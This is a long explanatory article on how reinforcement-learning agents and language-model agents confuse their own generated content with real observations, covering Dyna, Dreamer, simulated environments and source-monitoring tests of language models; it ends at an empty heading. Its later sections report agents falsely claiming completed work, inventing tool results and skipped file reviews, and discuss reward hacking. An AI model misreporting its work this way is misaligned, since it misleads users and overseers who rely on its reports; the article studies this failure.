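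A language model might identify its own words from role markers or from how unsurprising they are, but its training determines what it does with that information. If all the text marked as the model's own during training came from well-informed people, the model would learn to trust whatever appeared in its own turn, including its guesses. Training on its own attempts and their results could teach it to use the same marker differently.

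Ignoring everything the agent wrote would also be a mistake. The choice of a box carried no information because the agent made it blindly. But if an agent reads a file, summarises it and then loses the original from its context, the summary may be its only remaining evidence of the file's contents.

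## How do agents with world models keep imagined experience apart from real experience?

An agent that learns only by acting can need a lot of experience. DQN, which learned to play arcade games, needed 200 million samples. An agent with a world model can learn from fewer real steps because it also practises on simulated experience. But then it has to learn from self-generated content without being misled by it.

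### Dyna: one set of values for both

In 1990 Richard Sutton proposed a simple way to combine the two kinds of experience, called Dyna. The agent keeps a value, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. This estimates how much reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and then acts well. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, set out the original procedure:

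1. The agent takes action a in state s, then observes a reward r and the next state s′.
2. It updates Q(s, a).
3. It trains the world model to predict r and s′ from s and a.
4. It picks a state it has visited before and an action it took there, generates r and s′ with the model, and updates Q(s, a) again. It repeats this step a fixed number of times before it next acts.

Steps 2 and 4 use the same rule:

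Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here α is the learning rate, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next state. The rule moves the old value towards the reward plus γ times the value of that best action.

The update rule is the same whether s′ came from the world or from the model. Real and simulated steps run on different lines of code, so the program has access to the source of s′. But after the update, Q(s, a) is a single number with no record of what contributed to it. Similarly, people's estimates of how often they had seen a word also rose when they had only recalled it.

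Early versions of Dyna did not need to keep imagined experience apart from real experience. Their worlds were small and involved no chance, so the model could be a table of what had followed each action, and each simulated step exactly repeated a real one. A neural network also makes predictions about situations that were not in its training data, and some of those predictions are wrong.

### Perceived and imagined states in Dreamer

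Dreamer is a family of agents that learn mostly from imagined experience. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) used the third version on more than 150 tasks without changing its settings. That version was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

Dreamer's state has two parts. The first, h, summarises what has happened so far, and the second, z, describes the present moment. At each time step t, the program computes

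- memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- posterior: zₜ ~ q(zₜ ∣ hₜ, xₜ)
- prior: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ ∣ hₜ)

where a is the action, x is the sensory input and ~ means "sampled from". The posterior has seen the current input and the prior has not. In the terms used here, the posterior gives a perceived state and the prior a predicted or imagined one. The hat on ẑ exists only in the notation, and the numbers themselves carry no such label.

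Training pulls the prior and the posterior together by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q × ln(q / p)

The sum runs over the possible values of z. Suppose z only records whether a door is open. The prior probability of "open" is 0.7 before the agent looks, and the posterior probability is 0.95 after it looks. The divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.7) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.3), or about 0.2 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the prior probability had been only 0.05, the divergence would be about 2.65 nats.

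Most of the correction moves the prior towards the posterior. A second term, with a tenth of the weight, moves the posterior towards the prior so that the encoder produces representations of scenes that are easier to predict. This also makes perceived states more like imagined ones. Both terms switch off when the divergence falls below 1 nat.

The prior can't match the posterior every time, because it is computed without the observation of the door, so the best it can do is match how often each outcome occurs. If the door turns out to be open 70 per cent of the time after a given history, the ideal prior samples "open" 70 per cent of the time. Imagined doors would then be open as often as real ones, and even the discriminator that Gershman proposed for the brain could do no better than chance at telling them apart. Training stops short of this ideal, so some difference may remain, but nothing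 in the training is meant to preserve it.

The program surrounding the world model has to keep track of which experience is real and which is imagined. It starts from states in stored real experience and uses the world model's prior to generate 16-step rollouts. An actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates values, learn from these rollouts.

Dreamer treats experience differently depending on whether it is imagined or real. When it acts in its environment, it samples an action from the actor without simulating ahead, so there is no imagined state to confuse with the current one. When it trains the critic, it gives imagined rollouts a weight of 1 and replayed real experience a weight of 0.3. The real rewards help in tasks where the model predicts rewards poorly.

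Later work keeps this design. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the same alignment of prior and posterior. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), which uses DreamerV3 and two variants of it, the state again comes from the posterior during observation and from the prior during imagination. The losses from imagined practice can change how the agent acts, but they can't directly change its world model.

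### Learning from places that don't exist

Even so, an imagined state can distort the value an agent assigns to a real one. Aminmansour and colleagues showed this in BorderWorld, a grid with a goal in the middle and a border that the agent can never enter. In most places, going west reduces the agent's horizontal position by one. A neural network that has learned this pattern may predict that going west from a square next to the western border takes the agent into the border.

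Suppose the agent is beside the border, its value for going west is 0.2, and the border state still has a starting value of 1. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and no reward, one simulated step changes the value of going west to

0.2 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.2) = 0.55

When the agent actually tries to go west, it gets no reward, which may lower this value, but the next simulated step can raise it again. The agent can't visit the border state to find out that it is worthless. Aminmansour and colleagues call such a value hallucinated.

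One study tested five versions of Dyna on a 42-by-42 grid for 250,000 steps, averaging over 30 runs. Three versions updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states. They improved a little and then stalled, with high values for real states near the border. The other two used a backward model, which starts from a real state and generates a possible previous state. The agent then updates the simulated state's value towards the real state's value, so an impossible state may get a wrong value but doesn't pass it on to a real state. Both versions did much better.

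The researchers built BorderWorld to produce the failure, putting the error into the model by hand and giving every state a high starting value. They therefore repeated the test on three standard tasks with learned models and random starting weights. On two of them, Catcher and Puddleworld, the three versions that learned from simulated values did worse than an agent that used no simulation. On the third, balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three versions did better than that agent.

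Continuing to train the model on new experience didn't reliably solve the problem. A hallucinated value that is too high draws the agent to the place where it can collect data that correct the model, but one that is too low keeps the agent away, so it never collects those data.

The program in these experiments also stored a count, n, of how many times the model had extended each trajectory. Real experience had n = 0, so the count worked as a provenance tag. The program multiplied the priority of extending a trajectory again by βⁿ. With β = 0.5, a trajectory with three simulated steps had an eighth of its usual priority. But the tag only affected which simulations the agent ran, and Q(s, a) still contained no record of where its updates came from.

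### How a small error grows

A model can be accurate over one step and still produce a useless rollout, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose a model misjudges an object's position by 1 centimetre per step, always in the same direction, and the physics multiplies any existing error by L at each step. The error after k steps is

eₖ = L × eₖ₋₁ + 1

| Invented example | L | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 15 steps |
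|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pole that is tipping over | 1.2 | 1 cm | 7.4 cm | 72 cm |
| A cart rolling at a steady speed | 1 | 1 cm | 5 cm | 15 cm |
| A ball settling in a bowl | 0.8 | 1 cm | 3.4 cm | 4.8 cm |

The calculation assumes that the model's own error stays at 1 centimetre. In practice, this error may also grow, because the predicted positions become less like those in the training data.

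In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) recorded a simulated one-legged robot hopping for 450 steps and ran the same actions through a learned model 1,000 times. The predictions spread further and further apart and gradually lost the regular hopping motion.

### Short rollouts from real states

As a remedy, Janner and colleagues proposed branched rollouts, which are many short rollouts started from states the agent had really visited. Their program keeps track of which steps are real and which are simulated by putting them in separate stores, without labeling the states themselves. It trains the world model only on the real store and the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) on the simulated one.

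Janner and colleagues also derived a limit on how much worse the policy can do in the world than the branched rollouts suggest:

real return ≥ branched return − 2R × [γᵏ⁺¹ε / (1 − γ)² + γᵏε / (1 − γ) + km / (1 − γ)]

The return is the total discounted reward, R is the largest possible reward in one step, and k is the length of the rollout. The quantity ε measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the real data, and m is the model's error per step under the new policy. Longer rollouts reduce the first two terms because they depend less on the old policy, but they increase the last term because they contain more of the model's errors.

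With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the expression in brackets simplifies to 10 × 0.9ᵏ + 10km. The best length then depends on the model:

| Model error per step, m | Best rollout length, k | Value in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 or 1 | 10 |

The guarantee is weak even in the best of these cases, allowing a loss of 6.4R when the highest possible return is only 10R. The formula is more useful for showing why there is a best length. Under an earlier version of the bound, the best length was always 0, meaning the model was not used, because the bound relied on a very pessimistic assumption about how accurate the model would be after the policy changed. Janner and colleagues measured this accuracy and found that it held up better in models trained on more data.

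In the experiments with the hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Keeping them at 1 step preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but worse for training, and 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. On a four-legged robot, the method performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million.

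### Disagreement between models

A fixed rollout length is the same for every state, although a model may be accurate in some states and inaccurate in others. One way to estimate its reliability in a given state is to train several models on different samples of the same data and compare their predictions. If five models predict that a cart will be between 49 and 51 centimetres along a track, the agent has some reason to trust them. If their predictions range from 20 to 80 centimetres, it should stop the rollout or give it less weight.

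Janner and colleagues use several models more simply, picking one at random for each simulated step. This makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one model's mistakes. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length of each rollout to the model's uncertainty, so that rollouts stay where the model is reliable.

Disagreement among the models reveals gaps in the data better than errors the models share. In BorderWorld, several networks might all learn that going west reduces the horizontal position by one, and then all predict the same impossible step through the border. The disagreement score also doesn't show whether a state is simulated, since a confident prediction and a real state could both score low.

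### The gap between prior and posterior as an alarm

Once an observation arrives, the agent can compare it with what it predicted, as an animal does with an efference copy. In Dreamer, this requires no extra network because training already computes the divergence between posterior and prior. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton et al., 2023) used this divergence to detect lasting changes in an environment, such as cars in a video game becoming invisible.

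An alarm normally needs a threshold, and someone has to choose it. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead compare the gap with two other divergences. The program raises no alarm as long as

gap ≤ A − B

where A is how far the posterior is from a prediction made with neither memory nor image, and B is how far it is from an estimate made from the image alone. If A is 5 and B is 1, the gap may be as large as 4. If the image becomes hard to interpret without memory and B rises to 3, a gap of only 2.5 triggers the alarm.

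In unchanged environments, the new method's false-alarm rate was at most 1 per cent, compared with 17 to 43 per cent for an established method on the same four Atari games. The new method detected the invisible cars almost at once. It was much worse at detecting changed damping in a four-legged robot. Detection came about 90 to 113 steps late, and the method's score separated changed steps from normal ones barely better than chance.

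False alarms can also occur when nothing has changed. One agent had always crossed a room from left to right, so it had never seen the back of the door. When it did, it treated the ordinary view as new. In a related test with a fake goal, training the agent from both sides raised accuracy from 49 to 91 per cent.

An alarm triggered by a large gap between prediction and observation doesn't help the agent distinguish the two, because the agent must already know which is which to compute the gap. The alarm also can't check an imagined state that the agent will never observe, such as the outcome of an action it decides not to take.

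### Rejecting targets the agent can't reach

Some agents plan by imagining a state to reach and then working out how to get there. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the agent can't reach that target. In one of their games, the agent has to collect a sword and a shield before fighting a monster, and it can't drop either item. The target may be an impossible state, such as a map with no agent on it, or an ordinary state that the agent can no longer reach, such as being without the sword after picking it up.

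Their solution is an evaluator, a separate network that estimates how many steps, D, the agent needs to get from state s to target g. After each real step from s to s′, it learns from the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D is 0 once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends first. Estimates of D settle at a finite number if the target is reachable. Otherwise, every update adds another step, so the estimate keeps growing and the agent can reject the target.

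The evaluator needs training examples with targets that the agent cannot reach, because states that the agent reached later in the same episode provide no examples of failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore paired real steps with targets from the agent's generator and with states from other episodes. Half of the training examples still used targets from the same episode, since nearby reachable states matter most.

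In the sword-and-shield game, one agent's generator produced impossible targets about 3 per cent of the time and currently unreachable ones about 5 per cent. With the evaluator, the agent based fewer plans on such targets and did better on new maps. Dyna also learned better when it skipped simulated steps that the evaluator rated as unreachable in a single move. Errors of this kind had misled the agents in BorderWorld. All these tests used small grid worlds, where the researchers could calculate which targets were reachable.

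A follow-up, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), calls the evaluator a "firewall" and compares it to the way the brain evaluates beliefs. But the evaluator judges whether a state can be reached from the current one, not where the state came from. It would accept an imagined state that the agent could easily reach, and reject an accurate memory from before the agent had the sword. It is therefore closer to Schnider's reality filter, which is meant to stop people from acting on memories that no longer apply, than to a source label.

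### Simulated video

Dreamer's imagined states are lists of numbers that only its own networks can use. Other world models predict the future as an image or a 3D scene, a distinction that *Intent-driven embodied artificial intelligence* uses to organise its review of the field. Predicted images and scenes are easier for people to inspect, but they also look more like observations.

The fourth Dreamer, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded play. It did not interact with the game during training, but practised inside a video model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers treated 30 per cent of the training videos as separate images, which taught the model to generate an opening frame. A rollout can therefore start without a real observation, unlike the branched rollouts of Janner and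 colleagues.

The project page for *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* shows imagined sequences turned back into pixels and a person playing inside the model in real time. The part of the model that predicts rewards also detects success in imagined scenes. The agent needs this for practice, but it means that a success signal isn't evidence that anything happened in the game. The images aren't evidence either, so the program has to record which frames it generated.

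The alarm based on prior and posterior can't be applied directly to every world model. Some generate images without an internal state like Dreamer's, so Zollicoffer and colleagues had to compare the images instead.

### Language models as simulated environments

A language model can also simulate an agent's environment. The agent sends the model an action, such as a terminal command, and the model writes the response a real computer might give. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of simulation by letting an agent complete tasks in a simulated text game and then replaying its actions in the actual game.

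When the researchers simply prompted a model to act as ALFWorld, a game about household tasks, the agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time in the simulation. When they replayed the same actions in the actual game, only 3 per cent of the tasks succeeded. The agent's ability wasn't the problem, since it succeeded 93 per cent of the time when it played the actual game from the start.

In one task, the agent had to place two boxes of tissues on a coffee table. It typed a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The actual game would have answered "Nothing happens", but the simulator reported that the box was on the table. The agent then picked up the second box, which it couldn't have done in the actual game because it would still have been holding the first. Each later response was consistent with the false one, and the simulation ended in success. The simulator based its later responses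 on its own output, as in the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

Long and colleagues built a system called Trace2Env, which gives the simulator a collection of records from past sessions, with links to their sources, and a separate account of what is true in the current session. A program labels each retrieved record as supporting, uncertain or useful only for its format, so that a file from an old session doesn't turn up in the new one. The system also tests proposed changes on a copy of the current state before saving them. With Trace2Env, the agent's success rate in the simulated ALFWorld fell to 88 per cent, but the share of tasks that succeeded on replay rose to 85 per cent. In a second game, about science experiments, the replay rate rose from 45 to 60 per cent, still well below the 85 per cent the agent achieved in the actual game.

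The simulator sometimes has to invent content. If the agent opens a file that no record describes, a real computer would show the file's contents, so the simulator has to supply some. Its instructions are to write something plausible and to note this in a field called "uncertainty". Dreamer's state has no place to record that content is made up.

But this note is separate from the observation text. The program returns only that text to the agent, and saves only the action and the text in the session's memory. The simulator can also store uncertain beliefs in its account of the current session, but it has to add them itself. If the agent reopens the invented file, the simulator should return the same contents, as a real computer would. For the agent, those contents are observed, because they came from outside it. Anyone who wants to know whether the agent's success depended on a file that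 never existed has to check the simulator's notes.

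## What goes wrong when language-model agents take their own output for observation?

A language model that has learned from records of agents can continue such a record from any point. After a command to count the lines in a file, the most likely next text is a number, so the model can write the tool's reply as easily as the command. Models trained to use tools learn to produce a stop token after each call. The surrounding program can also stop the model when a chosen string, called a stop sequence, appears. The program then runs the tool and adds the real reply to the context.

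In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models, none newer than 2025, in a program without this safeguard. The models had simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The program set no stop sequence, and if a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the program accepted the answer without running the call. The share of runs that reported tool results without running any tool ranged from 0 to 42.5 per cent across models, and these figures are minimums. The problem was largely due to the program's design, but the wide range shows that the model matters too.

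People who see only an agent's answer can easily miss that it never ran its tools. Three annotators labelled 100 answers using a description of each task but not the real tool results. They accepted eight answers from agents that had run no tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rarely ran its tools, scored 63.4 per cent on a crude word-matching test, but 5.6 per cent when Gurram checked its calls and answers against the real results.

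### How an invented result spreads

Suppose a manager asks an agent whether March orders beat the target of 200 and, if so, to email the sales team. In this invented example, the program has a similar flaw:

1. The model writes a command to count the March orders in a file.
2. It doesn't stop there, and adds "Result: 212 orders".
3. The program saves all this text in the context without running the command, then asks for the next step.
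4. The model reads "212 orders", concludes that March beat the target and writes a command to send the email.
5. The program runs this command and returns "sent".
6. The model tells the manager that orders were 6 per cent above target and that the team knows.

Only the number in step 2 is invented. The later steps follow sensibly from it, and the confirmation in step 5 is real. In the records the model learned from, a number after "Result:" normally came from a tool and was worth trusting, so the model gives its own guess the same weight, as in the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. If the agent also saves the number to its long-term memory, the error can outlast the session.

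### When the program runs every call

Agents make related mistakes even when the program works properly. In one *Agent-Diff* run, Gemini 3 Flash opened a private chat and received its ID from the server. Two steps later it used a made-up ID instead, and the server replied that no such channel existed. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents in situations where they tend to go wrong, reports that they also sometimes invent a reply from a user who hasn't answered.

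An agent may also assume that an action worked when it had no effect. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated workplace had to message several people about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it issued a malformed command to switch to Mark's conversation. The screen still showed Mike's conversation, but the agent acted as if it had switched, sending Mark's password to Mike. Schnider's retired psychiatrist made a similar mistake when she kept looking for patients who weren't there.

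Other agents report actions they never took. *Agent-Diff* includes a task in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a shared "hub" and add eight files to it. Without documentation for the software, it tried a different feature and got an empty response. It then listed the existing collections, found only "Favorites", and noted that this wasn't the one it needed. In its final message, it still claimed to have created the hub, added the files and checked the result. Given the documentation, it did all three.

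An agent can also treat an intended step as done. In another run, gpt-oss-120b planned to delete a calendar called "Old Courier Shifts", carried out other parts of the plan, and reported that everything was complete, although it had never issued the deletion.

The two benchmarks classify such errors differently. Zhang and colleagues check whether an action conflicts with the task instructions, the session history or the current observation. *Agent-Diff* has separate labels for a false claim of success, an invented state of affairs and a claimed action that isn't in the log. Neither scheme classifies errors by where the agent got the false content, so *Agent-Diff* presents the forgotten deletion as an example of faulty reasoning, although it is one of the clearest cases of an agent mistaking a plan for a result.

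### How often agents made these errors

Zhang and colleagues compared models by freezing sessions just before a likely mistake and asking each model for the next action. When the screen hadn't changed as expected, another model, o4-mini, judged that the action relied on something false in 20.5 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 26.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38.5 per cent for GPT-4o and 56.4 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures don't measure how often the models err in ordinary work, because the researchers had picked moments at which agents had already gone wrong. The judge agreed with human labels about three quarters of the time.

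*Agent-Diff* covers whole tasks. Its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, found hallucinations in 36.8 per cent of 3,955 runs. The rate ranged from 12.3 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 61.7 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 48.4 per cent. These rates also include errors such as attributing to a tool abilities it lacks, so the share caused by source confusion is unknown.

Relevant documentation lowered the hallucination rate by 21.2 percentage points. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) likewise links false assumptions of success to a poor understanding of tools. An agent that doesn't know the right command is more likely to reach the end of a task without a real result to report.

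### Tests of frontier models in 2026

Newer models also misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files that fitted within their context windows. The researchers didn't break any tools or put the agents under pressure. They counted a file as read if the agent, or a helper agent it had started, saw even one line found only in that file. The results for four of the models, in 100 runs each, were:

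| Model | Read every file | Falsely claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 8 | 54 | 20 |

Across all 12 models, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9 per cent of runs, and in 52.8 per cent of those runs they claimed that the review was complete. Agents that made this false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

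Developers have reported similar behaviour in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its card for GPT-5.6, lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in one of them that Opus 5 may pass on claims from subagents (helper agents) without verifying them. A subagent's report reaches the main agent as a tool result, so it looks like an observation even if the subagent made it up.

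False reports can also rest on real observations. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". The tests and the upload were real, but the changes went to a different branch from the one the pull request used. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), false answers came mainly from agents that did not notice that a tool had given them faulty data. These agents knew where their information came from but drew the wrong conclusion from it or failed to question it.

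### When a model's history contains errors

A model's earlier answers can also affect the accuracy of its later ones. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, that probability falls to one half after about 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that p itself falls as a task goes on.

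In one experiment, models received a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones of their own, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so a longer context did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

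Each turn is scored only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so inherited errors don't explain the fall. If the true total is 40 but the history shows 45, a model that adds 7 and answers 52 is scored as correct.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 if the history was correct, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the program deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. Training with rewards for correct answers may also have made them less likely to continue a pattern.

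Sinha and colleagues compare self-conditioning to how models learn from examples in a prompt. A history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. This can happen even if the model doesn't treat the old answers as true, so self-conditioning isn't quite the same as mistaking its own output for an observation, although the model uses that output as evidence in both cases.

Thomas Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026) separated the two effects more clearly. The model kept a ledger for 400 steps. At each step it increased a counter by one, added two numbers and checked whether it had already seen the record's code. The main tests used Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off.

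Error rates differed between parts of the task, which a single accuracy score would have hidden. The counter had no errors in 8,000 steps, and errors in the additions did not clearly increase. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2 to 1.1 per cent of steps after step 200, partly because the model had to remember codes from further back.

Serval then added 10 to the counter in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When the program stated the correct count before every later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. The model could evidently use a reliable outside record, but without one it relied on its own last line.

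Irrelevant text before each step also made the counter fail in all 20 runs, and on one computer 5,072 of 8,000 lines then had the wrong count. Yet the model still added the two numbers about as well as before, so errors in one part of the history don't always make everything else worse. The experiment used only one small model, though, and a count that is off by a few still looks orderly, unlike the wrong totals in the earlier experiment.

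### Confusion or a rewarded false claim?

An agent that falsely says it saved a file may have mistaken its plan for a result, or it may have learned that such claims earn rewards. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction for software agents between reward hacking, where an agent exploits a gap in the requirements or the tests, and hallucination, where it acts on a requirement or a fact it has made up.

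The sentence "I saved the file" is the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at what else the agent does. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | The agent confused its sources | Training rewarded the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Give it a new task that needs the file | It tries to open the file | It creates the file first or works around it |
| Make an honest report of failure pay as well as success | It makes the claim as often as before | It may make the claim less often |
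| Label planned and completed steps more clearly | It makes the claim less often | It makes the claim about as often |
| Count errors in both directions | It sometimes reports finished work as unfinished | Its errors nearly always favour success |

The agent that sent Mark's password to Mike fits the first explanation better, because it acted on its false belief and gained nothing from it. Claude Haiku 4.5's claim about the hub is harder to explain as confusion, since the model had just written that the collection was missing. But the model may have written a success message simply because most records of agents at work end with one.

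Smyth and colleagues cite work suggesting that training with rewards can favour apparent success over honesty. Their own results can't settle the question, partly because they put every run that covered all the files into one category. They would therefore not have counted it as an error if an agent read every file but said it had skipped one.

Asking the agent afterwards which files it opened would be of limited help, because a correct answer would show that the information was available, but not that the agent used it when writing the report.

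Neither test rules out the other explanation. A habit learned from rewards may persist after the rewards change, and clearer labels may discourage false claims as well as confusion. The two causes can also work together. If training rewards reports of success and never penalises a failure to check the log, an agent may learn not to check. It would then mistake plans for results because of how it was rewarded, without representing its claims as false at the time.

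## Can language models say which words were theirs?

An agent that mistakes its own words for a tool's reply might still give the right source if someone asked. Psychologists ask people whether they saw a word or came up with it, and researchers can give language models much the same test. People have to answer from memory, but a model usually has the whole conversation in its context, so it may be able to look up the answer.

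Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave a version of the word-pair task to six open models, which anyone can download and run. They tested Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and four versions of Gemma 3 (two sizes, each with and without extra training that prepares a model for compression). All six had come out by April 2025, and they are much weaker than the Claude and GPT models that Smyth and colleagues tested for overclaiming.

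In half the trials, the model received two words and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received one word and a blank to fill in. It later had to say whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

The researchers arranged the conversation in three ways. In the first, the model gave the word and its source in a single reply. In the second, it gave the word, then answered the questions about it over the next few turns. In the third, it worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the test, in which it received only the first word of each pair and had to give the source of the second.

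### Immediate and delayed questions

In the first two arrangements, all six models correctly identified their own words every time. They were less accurate with supplied words. Llama 3.3 correctly identified 94 per cent of these in the first arrangement and all of them in the second, but the smaller standard Gemma 3 identified only 48 per cent in the second. This Gemma model tended to answer "internal", and a model that always gave that answer would also get a perfect score for its own words.

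Some errors began when models failed to repeat the supplied word. In the first arrangement, the same Gemma model made this mistake 63 per cent of the time. Models that made it were much more likely to answer "internal". The researchers counted that answer as wrong, although the word in the reply was the model's own. When this Gemma model repeated the word correctly, it identified the source correctly in all 53 cases.

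The delayed test reversed the pattern. Across all conditions, the models were right about 66 per cent of the supplied words and 48 per cent of their own. In half the conversations, the program told the model after each answer whether it was right:

| Delayed test | Supplied words correct | Own words correct | "External" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 49.9% |

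The last column follows from the other two. Feedback made the models answer "external" less often, which raised their scores on their own words and lowered their scores on supplied ones. The average of the two scores hardly changed, falling from 57.4 to 56.6 per cent.

Models varied widely around that average. Without feedback, most had a d′ near 0, so they could barely tell the two kinds of word apart. Llama 3.3 had a d′ of 2.0 with ten pairs, equivalent to about 84 per cent correct for a model with no bias. Feedback raised its d′ to 2.3.

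With feedback, the smaller standard Gemma 3 had a d′ of −0.95, so it tended to call supplied words its own and its own words supplied. A model that had lost all information about the source would guess, with a d′ of about 0. This model's answers still depended on the source, but the experiment doesn't show why they were reversed.

The feedback should also have made the test easier. While the models were still working through the pairs, it identified the type of the previous pair, so the conversation contained a written source label for each one. Most of the models still did badly. Accuracy feedback does help people. Ranjan and Odegaard (2024), in *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, found that it improved people's judgements about imagined items, and their confidence in those judgements, more than feedback about speed did.

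The models' confidence was almost useless as a guide to accuracy in the delayed test. On the six-point scale, it averaged only 0.001 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Without feedback, it was 0.06 points higher for right answers, and with feedback it was 0.06 points lower. Confidence varied far more between models than between right and wrong answers.

With feedback and ten pairs, there was only about a 34 per cent chance that Llama 3.3 was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, where 50 per cent would mean that confidence was unrelated to accuracy. This was partly because the model was more confident about one kind of word than the other. Among supplied words alone, feedback made its confidence a better predictor of whether its answers were right.

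### Is it the same bias as in people?

Without feedback, the models called 62 per cent of their own words external and only 24 per cent of supplied words internal. People made the same kind of error in Garrison and colleagues' word-pair task. Ranjan and colleagues see the models' results as consistent with Johnson and Raye's account, in which perceived items leave more sensory and contextual detail.

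The similarity between the models' bias and people's may be superficial. People do well above chance in these tasks, so their bias affects a judgement that also draws on real source memory. Most of the models had almost no such memory. One of the larger Gemma models called all its own words external in 376 of 400 conversations without feedback, which looks more like a default answer than a judgement about each word. A model that reads only text also gets no colour or sound with a supplied word. The same models made the opposite error when asked immediately.

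### Monitoring or lookup?

When the questions came immediately, the message with the blank was still in the context, so a model only had to check whether the user had supplied the second word. A person could do the same with the completed form in front of them. The perfect scores on these questions therefore don't require anything like human reality monitoring.

In the delayed test, too, the models could still see the earlier conversation. To answer correctly, a model had to find the first word of the pair there and check whether a word or a blank followed it. The low scores therefore suggest that the models failed to look up the pair, or to use what they found. They had to answer directly, and writing out the pair first might have helped.

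There may also be a technical reason. The researchers left the maximum context length at the software's default setting. If that was too short for some conversations, the earliest pairs would have dropped out and the models would have had to guess. Llama 3.3 did well under the same policy, so this is unlikely to explain everything.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested lookup more simply. The researchers put the same short text in the model's own turn, the user's turn or the system message, and asked the model who wrote it. They had prepared the text in advance, so its style gave no clue, and only the role marker and its accompanying formatting differed.

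To pass, a model had to answer "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for its own turn than for the others. Only 7 of 25 open models did. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the seven, gave that answer a probability of 0.77 for its own turn and at most 0.07 for the others. In these tests the text usually came at the start of the conversation. When it followed a request from the user, as a model's reply normally does, 5 of 17 models passed.

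Several of these models date from 2026, so the failures aren't confined to old ones. But a model that passes this test is only relying on the role marker, so it would also claim words that someone else had put in its turn.

### When someone changes the model's words

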